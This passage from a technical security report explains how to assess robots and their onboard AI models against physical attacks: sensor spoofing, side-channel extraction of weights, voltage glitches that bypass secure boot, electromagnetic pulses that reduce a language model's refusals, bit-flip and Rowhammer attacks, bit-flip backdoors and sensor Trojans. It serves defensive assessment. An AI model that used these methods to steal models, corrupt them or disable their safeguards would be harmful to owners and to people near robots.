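eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ + δ.

With δ = 1 centimetre and g = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres, and it shrinks once the attack stops. With g = 1.1, the error reaches 57 centimetres after 20 cycles and keeps growing even after the attack stops. An assessor can check which case a robot is closer to by briefly disturbing the sensor and measuring whether the robot returns to its path.

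Longer tasks give errors more time to build up. Under medium ultrasonic blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of tasks that varied the objects' positions but only 36% of the long tasks. Without an attack, it completed about 98% and 95%. Accumulated errors probably explain part of the drop on long tasks, but blur also cut success to 51% on tasks that varied the objects themselves, so difficulty in recognising objects contributed too.

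### What training against attacks gains and costs

Lu and colleagues then retrained the models with simulated camera attacks in 30% of the data. Against medium-strength attacks, the largest improvement was for OpenVLA under ultrasonic blur, where it went from completing 0% of the tasks that varied the objects to completing 67%. Under truncation, the same model still completed only 3% of those tasks, up from 1%.

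The team reports an average loss of about 3% without an attack, but the average loss in its published results is 1.4 percentage points. That average includes a much larger drop for pi0 on long tasks, from 85% to 77%. The team tested the retrained models in simulation against the same six attacks used in training, so these results don't show protection against a new attack.

Retraining can weaken a model in ways that general tests miss. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* found that training the SmolVLA model on images with simple lighting changes taught it to ignore colour. The retrained model still did well on greyscale images, but on real tasks that depended on colour it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% before. ChromaGuard, a training method that preserves colour information, raised success on these tasks to 95.0% in normal conditions and 88.8% under attack. Tests of a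 retrained model should therefore include tasks that depend on colour.

### Reporting each stage separately

Liu and colleagues recommend separate success rates for planning and execution. The planning rate is the share of tests in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the robot's final state meets it. Dividing the execution rate by the planning rate gives a rough measure of how often a bad plan leads to a bad outcome.

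Assessors also need separate figures for the sensor and fusion results. Suppose an assessor drives the delivery robot towards a soft dummy bin 100 times with a LiDAR attack and 100 times without one.

| Result | With attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR loses the bin | 90 | 3 |
| Fused obstacle map loses the bin | 30 | 1 |
| Planner chooses a path through the bin | 24 | 1 |
| Robot hits the bin | 12 | 0 |

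The attack succeeds against the LiDAR in 90% of runs, but its planning rate is 24% and its execution rate 12%, an execution-to-planning ratio of 0.5. Reporting only the 90% figure would exaggerate the danger, but reporting only the 12% figure would hide how much the robot depends on its camera, which kept the bin on the map in 60 of the 90 runs in which the LiDAR lost it. The same test at night might therefore end in many more collisions.

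The report should also separate safe stops from harmful movements. The task success rate in *Phantom Menace* counts an arm that stops safely and one that drops its load as equal failures. For the delivery robot, the assessor can record safe stops, wrong turns and collisions separately, along with the speed of each impact.

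## Measuring what the onboard model leaks through power and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker with a probe beside the onboard computer can learn about the model that steers the robot without changing the robot's behaviour. Researchers have used this method to recover the layout of neural networks, several thousand of their weights, and some of the data passing through them. They have not yet copied a complete trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, and a study from November 2026 explains why that is harder than the early results suggested.

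### Architecture, weights and data

The architecture is the number, type and size of a network's layers and the way they connect. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, set during training. The data consists of the inputs, such as camera images, and the outputs, such as words or steering commands.

The value of each secret depends on the robot. A company that adapts a published model has no architecture to hide, and most of its weights may also be public. LoRA, a common method for adapting models, trains only a small set of weights, and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief would then need only that set. The delivery robot's camera images need more protection than its steering commands, which its movements reveal anyway.

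An attacker who wants a model's weights usually first has to learn its architecture and how the chip carries out the arithmetic. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recovered two such details from an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Their method took about a third of a second to identify how many units worked in parallel and whether the network used 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, with over 95% accuracy. It only had to distinguish eight versions of one small digit-recognition network. It also measured power with a sensor circuit on the same chip, so it matters mainly where an attacker can load circuits onto the robot's FPGA.

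### Why a calculation shows up in the power

Chips represent each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit charges or discharges a tiny wire, which draws current, while a bit that keeps its value draws almost none. The changing current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A recording of the power or field during a computation is called a trace.

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, divide a chip's power use into four parts:

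P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise.

The chip's power draw is the sum of a part that depends on the data (P_data), a part that depends on the operation (P_op), a constant part and a random part. P_op reveals the architecture, because the time a layer takes and the pattern of power it draws vary with its type and size. A single trace may be enough to tell layers apart by eye. P_data can reveal weights and inputs, but on a graphics chip it is so small that attackers need thousands or millions of traces to find it.

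The attacker needs a leakage model to use P_data. The Hamming weight model assumes that power rises with the number of 1s in a value, while the Hamming distance model assumes that it rises with the number of bits that change when one value overwrites another. Suppose a register, a small storage cell in the chip, changes from 1 (00001 in binary) to 26 (11010). The new value has a Hamming weight of 3, and the Hamming distance between the two values is 4.

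### Correlation power analysis

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip does this in steps, each of which adds a product to a running total, also called a partial sum:

z_new = z + w·x.

Suppose the attacker knows the input x and has already found the earlier weights, which give the total so far, z. Only the weight w is unknown. The attacker guesses a value for w, calculates z_new for many inputs, and uses the leakage model to predict the power draw for each result. Correlation power analysis repeats this for every possible value of w and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the traces.

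In a small example, the secret weight is 5 and the candidates are 3, 5 and 6. The total so far is 1, and the attacker records four runs with different inputs. If the weight is 5, the new totals are 6, 16, 26 and 31, which have Hamming weights of 2, 1, 3 and 5.

| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 6 | Correlation with measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 14 | 12 | 17 | 20 | |
| Prediction for w = 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.47 |
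| Prediction for w = 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Prediction for w = 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.24 |

The correct guess stands out despite some noise in the measurements. The attacker doesn't need to know how much current one bit draws, because correlation doesn't depend on units or constant offsets.

If the total had started at zero, the guesses 3 and 6 would have tied for every input, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits to the left without changing the number of 1s. Brosch and colleagues also found the first multiplication a poor target, and attacked the first two weights together instead.

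An attacker who works through the partial sums can guess the weights one after another. For nine 8-bit weights, this takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, compared with 2⁷² combinations if all nine are guessed at once.

Chips that do many multiplications at once are harder to attack, because every unit adds its own power to the measurement. Brosch and colleagues measured the total power of an FPGA running at only 1 MHz. With one multiplication unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to find the correct weights. With eight or more units working on the same input, wrong guesses matched the traces better than the right one even after 100,000 traces. Finding no leak on the main power line therefore doesn't show that the chip is safe, because a probe close to the chip may pick up one part of it more strongly than the rest.

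### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

The best-known early attack is *CSI-NN*, which Batina and colleagues presented in 2019 and tested on microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household appliances. *TPUXtract*, by a team at North Carolina State University, targeted Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract weights from a graphics chip through its emissions. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are common in robots. *Kraken*, by several of the same researchers, attacked the newer of those boards and a desktop graphics card.

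| Attack | Target | Access | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI-NN | microcontrollers at 20 and 84 MHz | probe near the chip | architecture and weights of small networks |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU | probe near the chip | type and settings of every layer |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | heatsink removed, probe on the board | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | heatsink removed, probe on the board | 316 weights from one layer |
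| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | probe over the bare chip, chosen inputs | all 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken | desktop RTX 4090 | antenna up to 1 metre away, behind glass | partial information on single weights |

CSI-NN's microcontrollers carried out the multiplications one after another, so its success says little about graphics chips.

TPUXtract achieved a strong result, but only for recovering a network's architecture. The team tested it on full-size image networks, including ResNet-50. Earlier attacks compared traces with those of networks the attacker had already studied, and failed on unfamiliar ones. TPUXtract builds its comparison traces during the attack, so it also works on unfamiliar networks. The university said in its announcement, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91%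 accuracy". But the paper's abstract describes the recovery of layer settings, not weights, so a thief would still have to train the network before it could drive a robot.

BarraCUDA did recover weights, but slowly. On the older board, the attack needed up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. After that, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to extract. The target, EfficientNet-B0, has millions of weights, and extracting one million at that rate would take a single graphics card more than 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many cards. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the computing power to copy the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

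In the deeper layers of the 8-bit network, the chip adds four products in one step, so an attacker would have to guess four weights at once, which means 2³² combinations instead of 256. In the first layer, the attacker supplies the inputs directly and can isolate one weight by setting the other three inputs to zero. This is much harder in deeper layers, which receive their inputs from the layers before them.

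*Kraken* exploits parallel work in the board's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole matrices and combine the same weight with 16 different inputs at once. The attack predicts the power used for all 16 results and adds the predictions together, instead of treating 15 of the results as noise. The paper reports two averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000, and contrasts them with millions in BarraCUDA. The improvement over BarraCUDA's 8-bit attack is probably smaller, because that attack needed about 300,000 traces on average, although the chip in *Kraken* ran at a higher speed.

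In Kraken's long-range test, the team picked up weight-dependent signals from a metre away, through glass, while the desktop card ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The team then tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming it already knew the seven weights before each one. After 2 million traces, the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The team says that exploiting this leakage is not yet practical. The test shows that weight-dependent emissions can travel further than a few centimetres, but it does not show that a passer-by could copy a robot's model.

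### Recovering words and pictures

An attacker doesn't need to copy the model to get its input data. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on FPGA accelerators that reconstructed input images from power traces without knowledge of the network's parameters. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues target inputs on the Edge TPU through its electromagnetic emissions. To get a delivery robot's images this way, an attacker would need a probe inside the robot while it worked, which is much harder than studying a stolen robot on a bench.

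In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues showed in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* that a language model's words can leak too. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and held a probe under the board. Before producing each word, the model condenses the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large matrix to score all 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. The emissions during this multiplication depend on the word that follows.

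The first attack tried to identify the word from a list of 50, mostly about health and privacy. The team recorded about 2,400 traces for each word and turned them into spectrograms, images that show how a signal's frequencies change over time. An image classifier trained on the spectrograms identified the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, it was still right 89% of the time. Networks given the raw traces did barely better than chance, so a failed attack on raw traces is poor evidence that a device doesn't leak.

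The second attack estimated the hidden state and used it to rank the whole vocabulary. For words in the training set, it ranked the correct token first 94.3% of the time. For new words, the final version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of traces, but almost never in the top five. This level of accuracy may be enough to reveal the subject of a conversation. For example, an earlier version suggested "doctor" and "patient" when the word was "clinic".

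The third attack reconstructed the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the right keyword. However, every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word. The model's answer repeated that word, so recovering the answer already revealed most of the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could reconstruct a long private question.

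Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's speed, used an electrical trigger to mark the start of each computation, and didn't test a graphics chip. The training and test traces came from the same collection, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on one board would work on another. The findings are most relevant to a robot that runs a small language model on its main processor and produces words from a short, predictable list, such as spoken confirmations of commands.

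### Why a network is harder to steal than a key

The attacks on weights treat a network much like a cipher, with the weights as the key. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues tested the limits of that approach. Three of them had also worked on BarraCUDA.

One study simulated an attacker with impossible advantages, who knows the network's architecture and sees the exact Hamming weight or distance at every step, without noise. The targets were trained networks that sort small pictures into ten categories, using 16-bit floating-point numbers. For comparison, the study included an attack on AES, the standard encryption cipher.

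| Target | Size of the secret | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| 8-layer network | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 for an equally accurate copy; 150,000 not enough for every exact weight |
| VGG-11 (11 layers) | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 for an equally accurate copy |
| ResNet-18 (21 layers) | about 11 million weights | 200,000 not enough for a full copy |

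The number of layers affects whether the attack succeeds far more than the number of weights does. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but only the attack on VGG-11 succeeded. Within VGG-11, approximately copying the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The failed ResNet-18 attack used about 2,400 hours of graphics-card time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

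Real traces are much noisier. To find a realistic noise level, the team increased the noise in its simulation until the results resembled BarraCUDA's. This calibration used random weights and gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. The team then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 at the same noise level and let errors in earlier guesses affect later ones. With 12.24 million traces, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.7% of the second layer's.

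If the delivery robot's network ran ten times a second, collecting that many traces would take two weeks of continuous operation. An owner could collect them, but would still recover most of the first layer incorrectly.

### Floating-point collisions

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078.

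Suppose the running total is 10 and the next input is 0.1. Weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would add 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Each product is less than half the gap between 10 and the next number the chip can represent, so the total stays at 10 and the chip draws the same power. Guesses that lead to the same result like this are said to collide. If two guesses collide for every input, an attacker can't tell them apart, however many traces they collect.

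Running totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, which makes collisions more common. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with one of its nearest neighbours. At the second weight in a sequence, the two gave the same total for about half of the inputs, rising to nearly all inputs towards the end of long sequences. AES avoids this problem because it works with exact bit patterns and is designed so that a small change to the key alters many bits of the result.

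The Hamming distance model is less affected by collisions than the Hamming weight model. Copying the eight-layer network to full accuracy took 20,000 traces with Hamming weight, four times as many as with Hamming distance.

### Less variety in deeper layers

A network that recognises cars has to give the same answer for thousands of different pictures of cars, so it discards differences between pictures as the data passes through its layers. Values in deeper layers therefore vary less, and many are exactly zero because a common step called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Correlation power analysis relies on power changing with the data, so it has little variation to measure in these layers, unlike in a cipher, which makes its data look as random as possible.

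This difference affects which test inputs an assessor should choose. Random inputs suit a cipher, but in the trained network they produced less variety than ordinary photographs and led to more errors in nearly every layer. Networks with random weights are also poor test targets. In the simulation, their values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, and every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. BarraCUDA used random weights, so its success rate doesn't predict how well an attack would work on a robot's trained network.

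An image network applies the same weight at many positions in a picture, so attackers can recover some of the lost variety by choosing the position where the inputs vary most. Without this step, the team's attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

### Why an approximate copy is easier

A copied network may work as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a cryptographic key is useless with one wrong bit. The copy of the eight-layer network recovered from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, although some of its weights were wrong. Adversarial images designed with this copy fooled the original about as often as images designed with an exact copy.

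Small errors often disappear during the calculation. If a wrong weight changes ReLU's input from −3 to −2.9, the output is still zero. Rounding removes other errors. When the team changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few steps. Some weights can't be recovered because their input is always zero, but for the same reason they don't affect the network's answers.

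An incomplete copy is also somewhat useful. The team kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest, which took less training data than starting from scratch. The more layers it kept, the better the resulting network was for designing adversarial images. At a realistic noise level, however, the attack didn't recover even the first layer well enough for a working copy.

### What the evidence does not support

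No published result shows that an attacker can copy a robot's full trained network by holding a probe near it. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. Their attack failed at the first layer once they added realistic noise, and VLA models are usually much deeper than the networks they tested.

Power analysis may still be able to steal some networks. The November study tested only floating-point networks, while many edge devices use 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so changing a weight changes the total whenever the input isn't zero. That would remove most of the collisions, though not the loss of variety in deeper layers. The 8-bit attacks on the newer Jetson board also needed far fewer traces than the 16-bit attack on the older one. A shallow 8-bit network, or a small set of LoRA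 weights on top of a public model, may therefore be much easier to steal than ResNet-18.

### What to test first

Before measuring leakage, the assessor should check that an attacker cannot simply read the model file through a debug connector or after bypassing secure boot.

The next test is for leakage in general, which is much cheaper than an attempt to extract weights. The assessor records one set of traces while the network processes the same image repeatedly, and another while it processes random images, mixing the two kinds of run so that temperature changes affect both equally. At each moment in the trace, Welch's t-test compares the averages:

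t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of traces in each set. Values above 4.5 or below −4.5 count as a sign of leakage.

The result depends on the number of traces. If the averages are 100.1 and 100.0 and both standard deviations are 2, then t is 3.5 with 10,000 traces in each set and 5.0 with 20,000. An assessor who finds nothing should therefore report how many traces the test used. Long recordings also produce false alarms. BarraCUDA's 16-bit traces had 400,000 points each, of which about three would cross the limit by chance if the points were independent. The assessor should repeat the test and count only the points that cross the limit both times. Even then, a positive result shows that the emissions depend on the data, not that anyone can recover an image or a weight from them.

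If the architecture is secret, the assessor can then check whether individual layers are visible in a single trace. If inputs or outputs are sensitive, a classifier trained on a short list of likely images or words gives a better idea of the risk than the t-test. Weight extraction comes last and makes most sense for shallow networks, 8-bit networks and LoRA weights. The assessor should test it with realistic inputs on a trained model whose weights are known. Where a step of the attack depends on values recovered earlier, it should use the attacker's guesses, not the correct values. The report should give the share of weights recovered in each layer and the accuracy of the resulting copy. If these tests show a serious leak, masking or shuffling the computation can reduce it, but slows the computation somewhat.

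These findings also narrow the uncertainty in the earlier threat ranking. For a delivery robot sold to customers, copying the model from power recordings scored 9, with a possible range of 3 to 12. The November study supports a score of 3 if the robot runs a deep 16-bit network. Nobody has published a comparable study for an 8-bit network, so the planning score there remains 12. Reading the model file directly needs a separate entry in the ranking, because none of this evidence shows that it is any harder.

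## Assessing glitches, memory faults and implanted circuits

An attacker who disturbs the onboard computer for a fraction of a second may get the whole model file, which they would not get from weeks of recording emissions. Disturbing the computer while the model is running can also make the robot move wrongly. A supplier can build a weakness into a part before the robot is assembled.

### How a glitch makes a chip err

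A processor works in steps, and its clock sets their pace. During each step, signals travel through the chip's circuits, and at the next tick the registers store whatever values have arrived. The result is reliable only if

t_path ≤ T,

where t_path is the time the slowest signal needs and T is the time between ticks. Suppose T is 1 nanosecond and the slowest signal needs 0.9. If the supply voltage dips and signals take 20% longer, this one needs 1.08 nanoseconds, and the register stores an old or half-finished value. A clock tick that comes early, after 0.8 nanoseconds, does the same at normal voltage.

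An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces unwanted voltages in the chip's wires. A laser releases charge in the transistors it hits, which can switch them on or off. Voltage and clock glitches require contact with the circuit board, a pulse requires a coil very close to the chip, and a laser usually requires opening the chip's packaging. If one of these faults corrupts an instruction, the processor may carry out a different instruction or, in effect, skip one.

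Skipping the right instruction can defeat secure boot, the startup check that only authorised software runs. The chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the software and stops if it is invalid. If a glitch corrupts this check, the chip runs the attacker's software. Encrypted storage may not help, because the robot has to decrypt its model to use it, and software with full privileges can usually request the same decryption. A model with 3 billion 8-bit weights takes up 3 gigabytes, so an attacker copying it at 100 megabytes a second would need 30 seconds.

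Most glitch attempts fail because the glitch is too weak to have an effect or so strong that it crashes the chip. But if one attempt in 10,000 works and each takes two seconds, including the reset, an automated setup will succeed after about five and a half hours on average.

### What startup glitches have yielded

In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented a voltage-glitch attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. It gave them root access, meaning full control of the operating system. They extracted program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The attack required physical access to the computer, so it did not let anyone steer a passing car, but an attacker with a single computer could obtain both the manufacturer's code and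 a driver's data.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an earlier attack relevant to robot makers, on Nvidia's Tegra X2, the chip in the Jetson TX2 module for edge devices. A voltage glitch re-enabled a factory loading program that is supposed to stay disabled in shipped products, and the attackers used that program to extract decryption keys. Disabling a factory feature therefore does not protect a chip if a glitch can bypass the check that keeps the feature disabled.

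These results come from different machines than the side-channel studies, so a comparison of the two routes is rough.

| | Glitch during startup | Recordings of power or emissions |
|---|---|---|
| What has to work | one glitch, after perhaps thousands of failures | up to millions of traces, then a calculation for each weight |
| Yield | the exact model file and other stored data | on graphics chips, weights from one or two layers |
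| Effect of a deeper network | a slightly longer copy | errors that build up from layer to layer |
| Main obstacle | finding the right moment and strength for that chip | noise, rounding and parallel arithmetic |

For an attacker who wants a complete model, attempting a glitch is better than collecting side-channel traces, unless the startup check is unusually robust. This is true even though each extra trace adds a little information and a failed glitch adds none.

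The ranking of threats to the delivery robot needs an entry for electromagnetic faults at startup, which Breier and Hou rated as very hard for the first attacker but easy for anyone with a published procedure. For a robot sold to customers, these ratings give a threat score of 3 before anyone publishes a procedure for its chip and 12 afterwards. Unlike the score for power analysis, this score doesn't fall if the network is deep.

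### Debug ports left open

Engineers use debug ports to load software onto a new circuit board and find faults in it. Some ports let them stop the processor and read its memory, while others open a text console. If the manufacturer leaves such a port active, an owner with a cable may not need a glitch. On the points scale, this attack might score 3 for expertise and 0 for everything else.

*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a computer lacks secure boot, integrity checks on its stored model or locked consoles, an attacker can replace the model on the disk, reinstall the system software, or log in and edit the weights. For a moving robot, an edited model is a more serious problem than a copied one, because the edits can add behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

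An assessor should open a production robot rather than a prototype, which may have different settings. If the board has no connector, bare metal contacts can provide the same connection. The assessor should check whether a console offers a login or a startup menu, whether the debug port can read memory, and whether the robot will start with unsigned software. The assessor should also check whether every robot uses the same password or key, because opening one robot would then expose the whole fleet.

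### Pulses aimed at a running model

*FATCAT* mainly concerns computers without these easy openings. The team removed the heatsinks from two Nvidia modules, the Jetson Orin Nano and the larger AGX Thor, cooled the chips externally, and sent pulses into them with a coil. The pulses corrupted data at the memory chips or at the part of the processor that exchanges data with them.

Timing the attack was difficult because computation takes longer for longer prompts and its duration varies slightly between runs. The team used the graphics processor's emissions to decide when to inject the fault. Even emissions too weak to reveal a single weight can show an attacker when a particular stage of the computation begins.

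How long a fault lasts depends on what it hits. The computer usually loads the weights into memory once, so an error made during loading remains until the next reload. On the Thor, one pulse during loading wiped out a chosen layer of a language model, and the model then refused harmful requests at most about half as often. The file on disk was unchanged, so checking it would not have revealed the fault. Both modules encrypt their memory by default but don't verify that its contents are unaltered.

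The team also attacked a Jetson Orin Nano running SmolVLA on a real six-jointed arm. The arm lunged abruptly, and twice it moved as if to pinch one of the researchers. In one filmed case, the operator reached in and the arm reared up and lunged at the hand, all within 0.56 seconds. Software that checked for invalid numbers raised no alarm.

This is direct evidence that a fault in the onboard computer can endanger a person. The arm's movements were erratic, so it does not show that an attacker can choose where the arm goes. The attack also requires an open computer with a coil beside the chip. A cheaper setup, costing under $1,000, also caused faults on the Orin Nano, so access is a bigger obstacle than cost.

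A passer-by couldn't do this to a moving delivery robot. Someone in the depot could, but cutting a wire would be a simpler way to sabotage it. The advantage of the pulse is that restarting the robot removes the corrupted weights, and much of the evidence with them. After an unexplained movement, an operator should therefore save the memory's contents before restarting, if the computer allows it.

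### What one flipped bit can do

A fault in memory often changes a single bit, and the damage depends on which one. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number f. For ordinary values, it represents

(−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + f/1024).

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of e = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes 3 to 3 − 128 = −125.

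| Stored number | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 16-bit floating point | lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| 0.5 in 16-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 3 in signed 8-bit | lowest bit | 2 |
| 3 in signed 8-bit | second-highest bit | 67 |
| 3 in signed 8-bit | top bit | −125 |

The floating-point error is larger but easier to detect. Suppose the weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 2. The product should be 1, but the flip makes it 65,536, just above the format's maximum of 65,504. If the chip stores the product in this format, it records infinity, and later steps may produce results that aren't numbers. Software can check for both. A flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps and never makes the weight itself infinite, so a check for invalid numbers may find nothing.

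### Finding the few bits that matter

Random bit flips rarely do much harm to an 8-bit network. Attackers who target specific bits first estimate each flip's effect by multiplying the output's sensitivity to a weight by the change the flip would make to that weight. Suppose a weight is stored as the signed 8-bit integer 3, and each integer step represents 0.01. Flipping the top bit changes the weight by −1.28. If the robot's gripper moves 5 centimetres for each unit of change in that weight, the flip moves it about 6.4 centimetres. If the weight had a thousandth of that influence, the same flip would move the gripper less than a tenth of a millimetre.

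Researchers first used such searches on image classifiers, which failed after about 11 to 17 chosen flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robot policies in the Libero simulator. OpenVLA normally completed 88% of one set of tasks. It completed none of 50 after three chosen flips, but 80% after 300 random flips. On the other three sets of tasks, between one and five chosen flips were enough.

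The pi0 model and its successor pi0.5 were much harder to break than OpenVLA, requiring roughly 100 to 300 bit flips. OpenVLA reads its action directly from the network's output. The pi0 models start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps, which may dampen a small error. An assessor therefore can't assume that a result for one type of VLA model holds for another.

Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm running pi0.5. With 100 chosen bit flips, the arm succeeded in none of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 without flips and 16 of 20 with random ones. But they imitated the flips by changing the weights in software, in both this test and the simulations. They also assumed that the attacker knows every stored weight, which is realistic for a published model, but an attacker would first have to steal a private one.

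*FlipVLA* (2026) concerns backdoors created in VLA models through bit flips alone. A backdoor is harder to notice than failure at every task because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, so a short test run would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker's program flip bits in a victim's data without writing to that data. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

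Rowhammer had affected ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They flipped eight bits across four sections of its memory. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight reduced the accuracy of image networks by 56% to 80%. These flips occurred in physical memory, but the card's error correction was switched off.

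In *GPUThor*, much the same team (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation cards and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program reads unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Earlier attacks on graphics cards hid the important rows among decoys but read all of them equally often. *GPUThor* reads the important rows more often and times a burst of decoy reads for when the chip is likely to check.

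This many flips can overwhelm error correction, which on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two. Three wrong bits may go unnoticed or cause the correction to introduce an error. With error correction on, which Nvidia had recommended as the main defence, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the team also gained full control of the system from an unprivileged program.

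These results apply to a robot only if the attacker can already run a program on its graphics processor, perhaps through a third-party app. The tested cards are also made for workstations and cloud servers, and they use a different type of memory from Jetson modules. But earlier researchers flipped bits in the low-power memory of phones, so a robot's memory isn't safe just because it is a different type.

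| Study | How the bits changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | real Rowhammer, error correction off | large loss of accuracy in image networks |
| *GPUThor* | real Rowhammer, error correction on and off | crashes and full control of the computer |
| Gao and colleagues | changes in software | failure of VLA models in simulation and on a real arm |
| *FATCAT* | real electromagnetic pulses, plus simulations | fewer refusals and a lunging arm |

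Combining *GPUHammer* with Gao's results would require bit flips at exact positions in a robot's memory. Gao and colleagues point out that whether an attacker can reach those positions depends on the device and on where the model is stored in memory. They do not claim that the larger numbers of flips are achievable. For a delivery robot that runs only its owner's software, Rowhammer should rank well below debug ports and startup glitches as a concern.

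### Circuits hidden inside sensors

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a trigger activates it. Most research has focused on digital chips, where the trigger is a rare pattern of data. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put Trojans in the analogue part of sensors, before the signal is digitised, and triggered them from outside with light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software.

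One design adds a small monitoring circuit beside the sensor's normal signal path. The circuit draws so little current that it barely affects the measurement. When it detects a signal with the right strength or frequency, which in some versions must also last several seconds, it switches the sensor's output to a false value. That value can remain after the trigger stops. Another version disables the sensor by creating a short circuit.

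The other design adds almost nothing to the sensor and instead exaggerates an imperfection it may already have, such as uneven clipping in the amplifier. A sound that would not affect a normal sensor then produces a constant false reading. In one temperature sensor, the only change was a longer wire, which picked up more radio interference and made the largest errors nearly five times as large. An inspector who found such a change could easily mistake it for poor workmanship.

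Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors of six types: light, temperature, infrared, pressure, inclination and sound. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average, with a low of 82% for a light sensor whose packaging weakened the laser. Before activation, the altered sensors' readings were over 97% similar to those of normal sensors. The monitoring circuits never activated by accident, even during 72 hours of observation for the light sensors.

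Some effects were much larger than outside interference could produce in an unaltered sensor. With the same transmitter power, the attacker could silence an altered microphone from 5.1 metres away, compared with 0.5 metres for an unaltered one. An altered inclination sensor's reading shifted by as much as 159 degrees, while an unaltered one didn't respond. In simulation, a false brake-pressure reading made a car hit an obstacle, and a false inclination reading made an aircraft lose height.

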